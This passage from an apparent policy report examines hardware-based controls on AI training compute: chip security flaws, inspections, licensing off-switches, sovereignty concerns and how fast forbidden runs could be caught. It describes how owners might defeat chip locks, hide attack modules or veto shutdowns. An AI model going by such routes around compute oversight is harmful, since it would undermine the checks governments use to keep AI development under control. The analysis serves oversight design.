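Security flaws are the main technical objection to chips that enforce rules. Baker and colleagues note that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in protected-computing and related technologies made by Intel and AMD. Makers can fix some flaws with software updates but can't change the circuits of a chip they have sold. Even good protection has to withstand an owner with a laboratory and unlimited time. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham defeated Intel's and AMD's most advanced protections with a module that cost less than 50 euros.

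Shavit accepts that a determined owner can break a chip's defences, and relies on inspectors to notice the damage. Shavit thinks most attacks would leave marks that are almost impossible to hide. Attacks that use an added module may be easier to hide, because the owner could presumably remove the module before the inspection. A sealed enclosure would help, because the owner would have to open it to add the module.

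Baker and colleagues are more hopeful about separate monitoring devices. Engineers can keep such devices simple, publish their designs and fit them to chips already in use, whereas the maker of an AI chip has strong reasons to put speed before security. Security can also improve with sustained effort. People routinely broke into iPhones in the early 2010s, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones whose software was several years out of date.

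Even an off-switch that works perfectly creates a new danger, because whoever can refuse a licence can shut down another country's data centres during a trade dispute or a war. A hacker who stole the licensing key could do the same. The usual answer is to require several parties to approve any enforcement action. But if every party has to approve each new licence, any one of them can shut down the others by withholding its approval. If chips instead keep running until every party agrees to stop them, a violator can veto its own shutdown. Requiring a majority avoids both problems only if no bloc controls the majority.

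Baker and colleagues propose a compromise in which a few of the owner's own chips issue the licences and the overseer monitors all communication with them. The overseer can see every licence but can't refuse one. This removes most of the danger of foreign control, but it also means the licensing system provides evidence of violations instead of preventing them.

Sovereignty is a problem for both approaches. A government that won't let a rival switch off its chips may also be unwilling to let that rival's inspectors into its data centres. Shavit's plan lets owners remove any sensitive storage and send the sampled chips to a neutral site instead. China has objected even to the American export measures, as Chow (2026) reported in July in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. A state might accept checks that apply equally to all parties to a treaty but reject them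 as a condition of buying from one country. Koopmanschap and Barten leave such questions out of their analysis but warn that they may be more restrictive than the technical limits.

Chips already sold leave a lasting gap in oversight. Many of the older ones lack the necessary security features, and governments don't know where all of them are. Their share of the world's computing power will shrink as faster chips replace them, but more efficient training methods will let them train more capable models. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* argues that any limit based on training operations will therefore need continual adjustment, and eventually tests of what models can do. As the limit is lowered, fewer old chips are needed to exceed it, so an overseer can't just wait for them to wear out.

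### Can anyone stop the run in time?

Under the timing test from nuclear safeguards, the natural deadline for detecting and stopping a forbidden run is when it finishes, because the owner can copy the weights after that. The next table shows how quickly H100s could reach each limit at top speed. Real runs would usually take more than twice as long, because they usually achieve less than half that speed.

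| Limit in operations | With 10,000 H100s | With 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 28 hours | 3 hours |
| 10²⁵ | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁶ | 116 days | 12 days |
| 10²⁷ | 3.2 years | 116 days |

Monthly inspections might catch only training runs that take 116 days or longer. Even for those runs, a simple ban on exceeding the limit leaves inspectors too little time, because a snapshot can't prove a violation until the run has passed the limit. Under Shavit's figures, detection is guaranteed only for runs that reach twice the limit.

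A second, lower limit solves this. Three of the four proposals with a ban also require a licence or monitoring for runs a hundred times smaller. Suppose runs above 10²⁷ operations are banned, runs above 10²⁵ need a licence, and a state secretly trains on 100,000 declared chips. The run breaks the licensing rule on its second day. Monthly sampling designed for the lower limit has at least a 90% chance of finding it by about day 32. If governments then need 45 days to confirm the finding and force a halt, as in the earlier uranium example, the run stops on day 77, more than five weeks before it would reach the ban limit. A national regulator that could order a company to switch off the power the same day would have far more time to spare.

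The plan fails if the dangerous level is 10²⁵. A cluster of 10,000 chips could reach it before the next monthly inspection, and daily inspections wouldn't help if the response took 45 days. An overseer would need chips that refuse unlicensed work, or inspectors always on site with the authority to cut the power.

Seizing the chips after a training run has finished prevents the owner from training another model but doesn't recover the one already trained. Shavit points out that people could run copies of its weights on consumer graphics cards. Inspectors who obtained the training record could at least learn what the model was trained to do, and governments could then prepare defences and punish the owner.

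Self-enforcing chips cut the response time to almost nothing, provided they detect the forbidden run. But if an owner secretly breaks the locks, the overseer may get no warning. Random inspections of the enclosures could still reveal the break-in on declared chips, but hidden chips would not be inspected, so the overseer would have to rely on factory records, intelligence or a whistleblower.
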